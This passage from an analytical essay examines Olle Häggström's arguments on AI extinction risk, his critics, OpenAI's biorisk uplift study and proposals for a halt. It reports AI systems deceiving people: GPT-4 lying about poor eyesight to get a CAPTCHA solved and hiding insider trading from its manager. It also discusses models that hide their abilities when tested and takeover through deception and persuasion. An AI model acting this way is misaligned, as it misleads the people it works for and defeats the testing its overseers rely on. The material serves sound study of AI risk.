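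Häggström (2024), in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, checked the recording. He accepted the quotation and the translation, but pointed out that "probably" normally expresses uncertainty. Less than half a minute after the quoted passage, Tegmark asked what we can do today to change direction towards a more hopeful future. He then compared extinction through AI to a child cycling off a cliff despite repeated warnings, and added that our future can be much better than our past if we avoid the cliff. Almost an hour into the programme, Tegmark, who had lost an uncle and a cousin to cancer, said he thought a superintelligence under human control would quickly find cures for all diseases. Häggström gave the Swedish original and the time in the recording for each passage.

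He proved his point, since someone who predicts certain doom does not ask how to avoid it. But Sundin's reading had some basis. Tegmark gave no number, but his "probably" means more likely than not, which is a far gloomier forecast than a 10 percent risk. The hopeful passages do not soften it much, because they describe what could happen if humanity changes course. Sundin could fairly have said that Tegmark expects catastrophe on the present course and believes we can still choose another.

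Häggström also accused Sundin of deciding "to simply lie" and of gambling that *Quillette*'s readers knew no Swedish. His evidence shows a serious misrepresentation, but not that it was deliberate. Sundin had also printed the word "probably" in English, directly above his comment. The accusation distracts from a demonstrable error by making a claim about motive that nobody can check.

In a comment thread about a man who had exaggerated an opponent's view, one reader suggested that Sundin, Tegmark and Häggström were just playing different roles in a game to draw attention to the issue. Häggström found this close to offensive, given that humanity's survival is at stake. He answered that Sundin belongs to a camp of accelerationists, people who want to speed up AI whatever the consequences and with no thought for safety. This exaggerated what Sundin had written in *Aftonbladet*, where he attached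 conditions to how AI should be used and by whom.

### Lex Luthor

Häggström ended the post by complaining that Sundin continued "to grossly misrepresent the point of my Lex Luthor thought experiment", even after a long and tedious exchange of emails in December 2023. He had already written a newspaper article and two blog posts about Sundin's writing that year and said he was sick of it, so he didn't restate the thought experiment or explain how Sundin had distorted it. Readers therefore can't judge the complaint from the post.

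Lex Luthor, Superman's enemy, has no superpowers and relies on his intelligence. The name suggests that the thought experiment is about how much harm a mind can do without physical strength. Häggström takes up that question in his 2024 paper on AI ethics and AI safety. He had already told a reader of his Bostrom review that a superintelligence would not need humanoid robots, and in the paper he explains that an AI can use people instead if it is good enough at deception and persuasion.

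He mentions two early signs. While OpenAI was testing GPT-4, the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA after claiming to have poor eyesight. In a simulated trading firm, GPT-4 traded on inside information and hid this from its manager. Häggström calls these cases isolated and relatively harmless. They show that a language model can deceive people while carrying out a task. To take over the world, an AI would have to deceive or recruit very large numbers of people while others tried to stop it, and two small incidents cannot show how likely that is.

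### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many of Häggström's critics share his distrust of the AI companies but think he is worrying about the wrong thing. Moa Johansson, an AI researcher at Chalmers, co-wrote an article in *Göteborgs-Posten* that accused him of scaremongering. In *AI*, a 2023 article in GU Journal, she said that ChatGPT was impressive but "nowhere near general intelligence", and that making a neural network larger does not guarantee superintelligence. She wanted people to concentrate on fraud, fake information, political influence campaigns and the models' energy use. Häggström told the magazine that AGI would most likely arrive within a decade, possibly as early as the following year. Johansson was right that the models of 2023 posed no imminent risk of extinction, but Häggström was mostly worried about their successors. Her point about size is a reason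 to doubt that those will be superintelligent, but not a reason to be confident that they will be harmless.

Another critic, Wickberg, wrote in *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt* that only the technology companies profit from the image of a dangerous superintelligence. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take a similar view in *The AI Con*. They answer "no" to the question of whether AI will take over the world, and treat such fears as a symptom of corporate hype. Bender had earlier helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Horgan explains the argument behind the phrase, which is that the models understand language no better than parrots do and worsen climate change and inequality.

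Häggström's paper on AI ethics and AI safety is his most careful answer to the charge that AI safety distracts from present harms. AI ethics, unlike AI safety, deals mainly with the harms of present systems, such as bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy. He had expected each community to accuse the other of taking attention away from it, but he found that the calls in the literature for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

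He then asks whether AI safety takes attention away from AI ethics. Safety gets an amount of attention A, ethics gets B, and C is their sum. If C is fixed, B falls whenever A rises. But warnings about extinction may make people care more about the effects of AI in general, which would raise C. B rises whenever C grows by more than A. For example, if A rises from 40 to 60 while C rises from 100 to 130, B rises from 60 to 70.

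Häggström cites two preliminary studies. Erich Grunewald examined measures of attention and funding after the surge of news about extinction in spring 2023 and found that AI ethics seemed to have gained substantially over the rest of the year. However, GPT-4 had come out just before the surge and could have increased interest in both fields. Friedrich avoided this problem with an experiment, in which people who first encountered concerns about AI safety showed more support for addressing AI ethics problems, though support in an experiment is not the same as funding or legislation. The evidence supports Häggström's limited conclusion that critics are premature in being so certain that safety crowds out ethics.

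Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, money spent on it is wasted even if AI ethics loses nothing. Häggström agrees that there would then be a strong case for spending the money elsewhere, so he sets out his argument for the danger again. He says his opponents in AI ethics rarely explain what is wrong with that argument.

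### Explaining the opponents

The paper becomes weaker when Häggström tries to explain why these opponents persist. He suggests that speakers who keep joking about the *Terminator* films may come to believe their own jokes, and that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups have trouble with a danger that would kill everyone equally. He labels all this speculation. His explanations are politer than Pinker's, which attributed Torres's criticism to Torres's career, but they are no better as evidence about AI. Häggström himself objected to Pinker's explanation in 2019 and compared it to what climate change deniers say about climate scientists.

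A third suggestion concerns his own side. Many AI safety researchers are longtermists, who stress how much our actions matter for the vast number of people who may live in the future. Häggström still accepts that argument but has become less keen on using it in public, because talk of people living thousands of years from now may make the danger sound less urgent than it is. He could instead say that AI may kill us and our families within years.

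By 2024, Torres was among Häggström's opponents. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had traced AI safety and accelerationism to the same family of futurist movements. On this account, even researchers who now want to slow down will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think alignment is solved. Torres considers superintelligence a Western and colonial project that can bring nothing good. Häggström concedes that there are signs of such a link, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a warning about extinction and kept racing. He could have conceded more, because three months earlier, in his post about the radio talk, he had endorsed Tegmark's position, in which a controlled superintelligence plays a key part in a bright future. Torres is thus right about what some safety advocates eventually want, but there is a real difference between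 wanting superintelligence only once it is safe and racing towards it now.

Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting short a quotation in which Geoffrey Hinton said that being replaced by smarter machines is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They left out the last 14 words, where he added that bias and discrimination are already happening and need urgent attention. Torres had earlier caught Pinker misusing Russell's words in much the same way.

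### "Too stupid" or "too smart"

Häggström ends the 2024 paper by calling on the AI ethics and AI safety communities to unite against the accelerationists. The two communities have a common interest, since a company that cannot stop its chatbot from producing racist slurs cannot be trusted to control something far more capable. When the paper appeared as a book chapter, *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström (2026) still recommended the alliance in its abstract.

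On 28 April 2026, Häggström published *On The AI Con by Bender and Hanna*, with the subtitle "I am not offering a book review". In July he turned to the wider outlook that the book represents, in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*. He divides the people who warn about AI into those who think it is dangerous because it is too stupid and those who think it is dangerous because it is becoming too smart. He puts himself in the second group, and now doubts that people who disagree about something so basic can work together.

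His main complaint is that critics who call AI stupid keep underestimating it. In 2023 he described "stochastic parrot" as a mocking label that fitted each new GPT model less well. His example in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public that April because it was so good at cyberattacks. A system can hardly be dangerous in that way without being competent. Suvrat Raju, who shares much of Bender and Hanna's suspicion of the industry, made a related criticism in *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (2025). Raju called their book a valuable intervention but found in it a "puzzling reluctance" to recognise genuine advances.

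Häggström says that critics usually either give no argument for thinking AI's limitations are permanent or argue that AI is only a mass of simple mathematical operations. He answers that the brain is only a mass of colliding atoms and particles, and it is intelligent. That refutes the claim that simple parts can never add up to intelligence, though it does not show that language models are intelligent. In *Are large language models intelligent?* (Häggström, 2023), he dealt with a related argument by asking readers to imagine testing his own intelligence with a riddle that leads from a French museum to a painter to a cartoon character. Nobody would conclude from a wrong answer that nothing was going on inside his head, and he wants people to judge AI by the same standard.

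Each side also accuses the other of helping the companies. Wickberg, Bender and Hanna think that frightening stories advertise the product. Häggström thinks that belittling AI keeps the public calm while technology billionaires race ahead, and that those who do it "bear a grave responsibility". Both effects are possible, but neither is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Häggström makes this point about Anthropic's warnings in the same essay. He thinks people can assess the warnings without settling whether the company issues them for commercial reasons, because many independent researchers share its concerns.

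Häggström is particularly impatient with the complaint that AI risk is science fiction. In his slides for a 2023 webinar, *AI risk as a global environmental problem* (Häggström, 2023), he quoted the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". When a Swedish professor of computer science told Häggström that his arguments seemed inspired by science fiction, Häggström replied by email that Hollywood had long been more willing than academic computer science to ask where AI was heading. He wrote that the blame for that "lies squarely on you and your fellow computer scientists". He reprinted the passage in the July essay, where he admitted that the words were harsh but stood by them.

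The history in that reply has some force, but the professor was one of the people Häggström needed to persuade, and blaming a whole profession is a poor way to begin. His bluntness works better when he gives readers evidence they can check, as with Russell's eight paragraphs and Tegmark's radio talk. He knows it can be counterproductive, and on LessWrong he agreed with a critic that one of his habitual interjections "will typically not facilitate good discussion".

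## What he says companies and governments should do

### A taxi and a drawbridge

Häggström thinks the AI companies are putting everyone's life at risk without having asked. He made the case at length in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), written in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5. He asks readers to imagine taking a taxi with two close relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Nobody sane would say yes. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who had to decide whether to release GPT-5.

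He admits that the comparison is imperfect. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new model causes a catastrophe. The stakes are also far larger, since eight billion lives are at risk and the reward is a useful product for many millions of people. And the driver at least asked. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. It is doubtful that the larger stakes do, because the possible benefits are larger too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A fairer version of the story would have the taxi taking a sick passenger to hospital.

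The paper also cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Before the test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but the report Häggström quotes ends by calling further work "highly desirable". He found similar wording in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which said the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but that "further research is needed". However, his own reference list dates the physicists' report to 1946, so its last sentence is weak evidence of what they believed before the test.

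Häggström does not demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. If an AI model has a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected death toll is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything.

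The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept to continue AI development. His own is 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to state his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against accepting a 2% risk for every new model. After 35 releases, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49%. That calculation treats each release as an independent risk, though surviving one model should make people somewhat less worried about a similar one.

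Häggström concedes that he cannot simply apply medicine's rule of informed consent to AI. If each of eight billion people had a veto, nobody could carry out any large project, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people could not opt out. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. But elections are national, and American voters cannot consent on behalf of Swedes. This is one reason he wants binding international agreements to follow soon after regulation in the United States.

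### Sam Altman

Altman cannot claim to be unaware of the danger. Häggström quotes him as saying, before he helped found OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime there will be great companies created". In 2023 Altman spoke repeatedly of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case. After OpenAI's board briefly removed him that November, he went quiet on the subject. Häggström wonders whether Altman had found new evidence that AI is safe or had realised that such talk was bad for business.

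In July 2025 Altman wrote on Twitter that a new model had finished his weekend coding project in five minutes, and that he was not sure how he felt about it. Häggström called him a creep and told him, in capital letters, not to build the machine. He admitted this was worse language than he usually uses but considered it warranted.

In the August paper, Häggström is calmer about motives. He suggests that the companies' leaders tell themselves that someone else will build superintelligence if they don't, that it had better be them, and that they will solve alignment in time. He also suggests that the market rewards them for hurrying. He traces the distrust between companies from OpenAI's founders, who distrusted DeepMind, to the founders of Anthropic and xAI, who distrusted OpenAI. He adds that explaining the leaders' behavior does not excuse it. His case against the companies does not depend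 on these guesses, because taking such a risk without permission would be wrong whatever the motive.

### Who has to prove what

Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he thinks their current tests cannot do this. No finite number of tests covers everything users will try. A model that detects it is being tested may hide its abilities, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that the model will not deceive them. Testing also puts the testers at risk, because a model that is dangerously good at manipulation could manipulate them. He concludes that the procedure is largely circular and "strictly speaking, useless". This goes too far, since his objection applies to reassuring results, while a test that reveals a dangerous ability is useful even if the model is deceptive.

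He had examined one such result in February 2024. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone attempted five tasks, covering the stages from the idea for a biological weapon to its release, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift".

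Häggström objected that significance testing guards against the wrong mistake. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of finding one (a type I error), but it sets no such limit on the chance of missing a real effect (a type II error). He thinks this makes sense in ordinary science, where researchers build careers on discovering effects and their enthusiasm needs a check. In a safety test, a false alarm does comparatively little harm, while a missed danger could contribute to a catastrophe. He therefore argued that the burden of proof should fall on whoever says the risk is zero or negligible. He also found it far-fetched that GPT-4, which helps with so many intellectual tasks, would be no help with this one.

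A study of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose GPT-4 improves scores by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals' scores vary). With 25 people in each group, the measured difference has a standard error of √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 0.28 standard deviations. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant only if it is larger than about twice that, or 0.57. Since the true effect is 0.5, the measured difference falls short about six times in ten. OpenAI instead used one-sided tests, which detect improvements more easily, but corrected them for the many comparisons it made, which makes improvements harder to detect. OpenAI notes in a footnote to its report that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested nothing else.

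Häggström was right that the result offers little reassurance, but he could have given OpenAI more credit. In the same report, OpenAI says that false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives, and it calls for better statistical methods. The report's weak point is its summary, which describes "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this phrase might overstate the findings. "At most" implies an upper limit, and failing to reach significance does not establish one. A confidence interval would have shown how large an uplift was compatible with the data. Someone would still have to decide how much help to a terrorist is too much, and OpenAI admits that it does not know.

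Häggström also complained that the study might serve as a "miniature training camp" for bioterrorists. OpenAI had checked participants for criminal records, based each task on a different pathogen and deliberately kept the number of participants low. Häggström replied that no screening is infallible. His two complaints conflict, because the obvious way to reduce type II errors is to recruit more people. He recognized this, and answered that a company that fears its product might cause a catastrophe should not release it or, better still, not build it.

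In a later experiment, Scale AI found that non-experts using language models beat a group with only internet access on nearly all the biology tasks, and sometimes beat experts. The experiment involved no laboratory work, so the results concern knowledge and planning. They show that a non-significant result for one model is weak evidence about its successors, though they do not prove that GPT-4 gave real help in 2024.

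### Two kinds of pessimism

In 2021 Häggström thought it unrealistic to ask people not to build advanced AI. His Swedish book *Tänkande maskiner*, published that year, advised readers to drop the idea of halting AI because they would find themselves opposing an entire world. In March 2023 he translated this advice and called it a "misguided passage". By then he found the risks so alarming, and the technical solutions so uncertain, that he wanted regulation to buy time.

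Häggström (2024), in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, explains why giving up on such measures is dangerous. Pessimism about solving alignment may discourage some researchers, but he expects them to keep working because the problem is so interesting. An agreement not to build an AI that might wipe out humanity, however, depends on each participant's trust that the others will hold back. If companies or countries expect everyone else to race, they race too, so pessimism about an agreement is self-fulfilling.

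Häggström criticized Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose report *Situational Awareness* he otherwise admired. Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States race to AGI. He was optimistic about alignment but thought China would hold back only if an obviously superior America forced it to. Häggström called this combination "super dangerous".

A reader asked in the comments why China should be any more cooperative than Aschenbrenner expected. Häggström answered that he had little evidence either way, but called it crazy to assume that Chinese leaders had no interest in avoiding the destruction of the world. He said they were already nervous about giving their technology companies too much power, and might not want an AI that could outcompete Xi Jinping. The reader replied with Aschenbrenner's own reasons, that a country months behind might stay behind permanently, that cheating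 on a treaty would be easy, and that governments have struggled even with climate agreements. Häggström accepted that China faces conflicting incentives, but thought Aschenbrenner was far too certain about how it would weigh them.

Two games from game theory help to explain the disagreement between Häggström and Aschenbrenner. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so more trust would change nothing. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Häggström's warning about self-fulfilling pessimism applies only if the situation is something like a stag hunt, yet in his 2025 paper he compares the companies to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Which game fits better probably depends on alignment. If whoever wins the race is likely to die along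 with everyone else, there is little reason to win, and holding back becomes attractive. If the winner can control the AI, each side will fear coming second. Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment therefore supports his pessimism about China, and Häggström's hope for an agreement depends on leaders in both countries coming to share his fears.

### Three ways to survive

In May 2026, Häggström, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, listed the main ways in which things might still turn out well.

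1. A technical obstacle stops AI from improving before it can overpower humanity.
2. Alignment turns out to be much easier than expected, or even solves itself.
3. People stop the race and keep it stopped, either indefinitely or until they have guarantees that it is safe to go on.

The categories can overlap. For example, an obstacle might delay superintelligence until 2070 and give researchers time to solve alignment. Häggström takes all three seriously, and thinks easy alignment is somewhat more likely than Yudkowsky does, mainly because the question is so difficult that everybody may be confused about it. But he will not bet humanity's future on an obstacle or on easy alignment. He claims that people who oppose a halt are implicitly making that bet, and asks them to say how confident they are and why.

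That does not follow, because people may also oppose a halt if they think the attempt would fail and do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives humanity a 40% chance of surviving an unchecked race. A successful halt would raise this to 95%, but a failed attempt would leave less careful developers in front and lower it to 30%. If the attempt has a 10% chance of success, the overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 36.5%, so this person has reason to oppose the attempt even though they expect a catastrophe. If the attempt has a 20% chance of success, the overall chance of survival is 43%, and the same person should support it.

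In a footnote, Häggström dismisses the view that a halt is impossible as "fatalistic and self-fulfilling crap". He had given a better answer in January. *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (Häggström, 2026) describes a podcast conversation in which Adam Cwejman, political editor of *Göteborgs-Posten*, listed the political and commercial obstacles and concluded that "the die is cast". Häggström agreed that the obstacles exist but thought it premature to call them insurmountable when nobody had seriously tried to overcome them. This is a good reply to someone who is certain of failure, but it is less effective against someone who thinks success is merely unlikely and fears what a failed attempt would do.

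In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. The last reason is a bet on alignment, as Häggström would predict, but Häggström's scheme doesn't include the other two.

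Häggström would not proceed even if researchers solved alignment tomorrow. He wants people to think first about who would hold power, whether life would still have meaning once AI could do everything, and whether anyone may uproot other people's lives without their consent. So the dispute is partly about what sort of future is worth having, and it would continue even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

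### "You need to stop the car!"

In June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI warned about AI that improves itself. Anthropic's report said the world would benefit from having the option to slow down, but rejected a pause by Anthropic alone, because competitors with weaker safety standards would catch up. Headlines around the world nevertheless reported that both companies wanted a pause. Häggström, who read the report more carefully, concluded that the companies would not stop voluntarily and that governments had to make them. He argued that nobody can identify the last safe moment, so people will stop either too early or too late, and too early is far better. This reasoning alone would have justified stopping ten years ago. The urgency now comes from his short timelines, and in November he called for the "emergency brakes".

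Amodei proposed in September that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Häggström compared this to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote. After Amodei published a follow-up essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) attacks the essay's promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add up to twelve weeks. Amodei had described the waiting period as an experiment and a first small step, but it is hard to see how twelve weeks could give safety research time to catch up.

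Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, also finds Amodei's plan inadequate, and he addresses the problem of competitors, which the analogy of the car in the fog leaves out. He thinks safety will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore requires an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. In his November post on Paul Christiano's interview, Häggström relayed the point that the companies' security is so poor that foreign powers could steal their models and discoveries, which makes it harder to stop even after developers realise a system is dangerous.

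### Sweden, Europe and the rest of the world

Häggström signed two open letters in 2023, the March appeal for a six-month pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May. In the week beginning 30 October that year, President Biden issued an order on safe AI, and governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first global summit on AI safety. The United States, China, India and the EU were among those that signed a declaration there warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Häggström thought the letters had helped make these steps possible, and he was more hopeful than he had been the week before. He noted that neither the order nor the declaration was binding regulation. China's signature is some evidence that its leaders can take the danger seriously, though it does not show that China would accept limits on its own companies.

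A month later he quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz at length to describe the policy he wanted. Companies would register large data centres and any training run that uses more than about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Governments would gain the power to halt training when a model's expected abilities became dangerous, and would extend the rules to other countries. In practice, this would ban the public release of the most capable models' weights (the numbers that make a model work), because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

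Häggström wrote that the AI companies were playing Russian roulette with humanity's survival. He also told ordinary Swedes what they could do, such as talking to colleagues, writing to members of parliament, demonstrating and phoning a radio show. He rejected the excuse that Sweden is too small to make a difference, since it can act through the UN, the EU and NATO. The head of the government's new AI commission had spoken of AI as "love and empathy" and complained of too many alarming reports. Häggström was unimpressed, but saw this as all the more reason to lobby the commission's members.

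Häggström found some encouragement in the US Senate. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning about humanity's continued existence and suggested that Altman might have meant jobs. When Blumenthal chaired another hearing in September 2024, Häggström thought the senator understood the issue very well. This is only one senator, but Häggström's strategy depends on politicians being able to learn in this way.

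In June 2026 the US government classified Anthropic's new model Fable as a dangerous weapon, and the company shut off access to it days after its release, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026). In the subtitle of a 15 June post on the future of Europe, Häggström presented the suspension as a warning to people who, like him, had neglected the geopolitics of AI. The episode gives his proposals some support, because it shows that a government can get a leading model withdrawn quickly. But the security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by the Center, assumes that rival models are at most a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year. Stopping a single company would therefore gain little time, and a lasting halt would have to include developers outside Washington's control.
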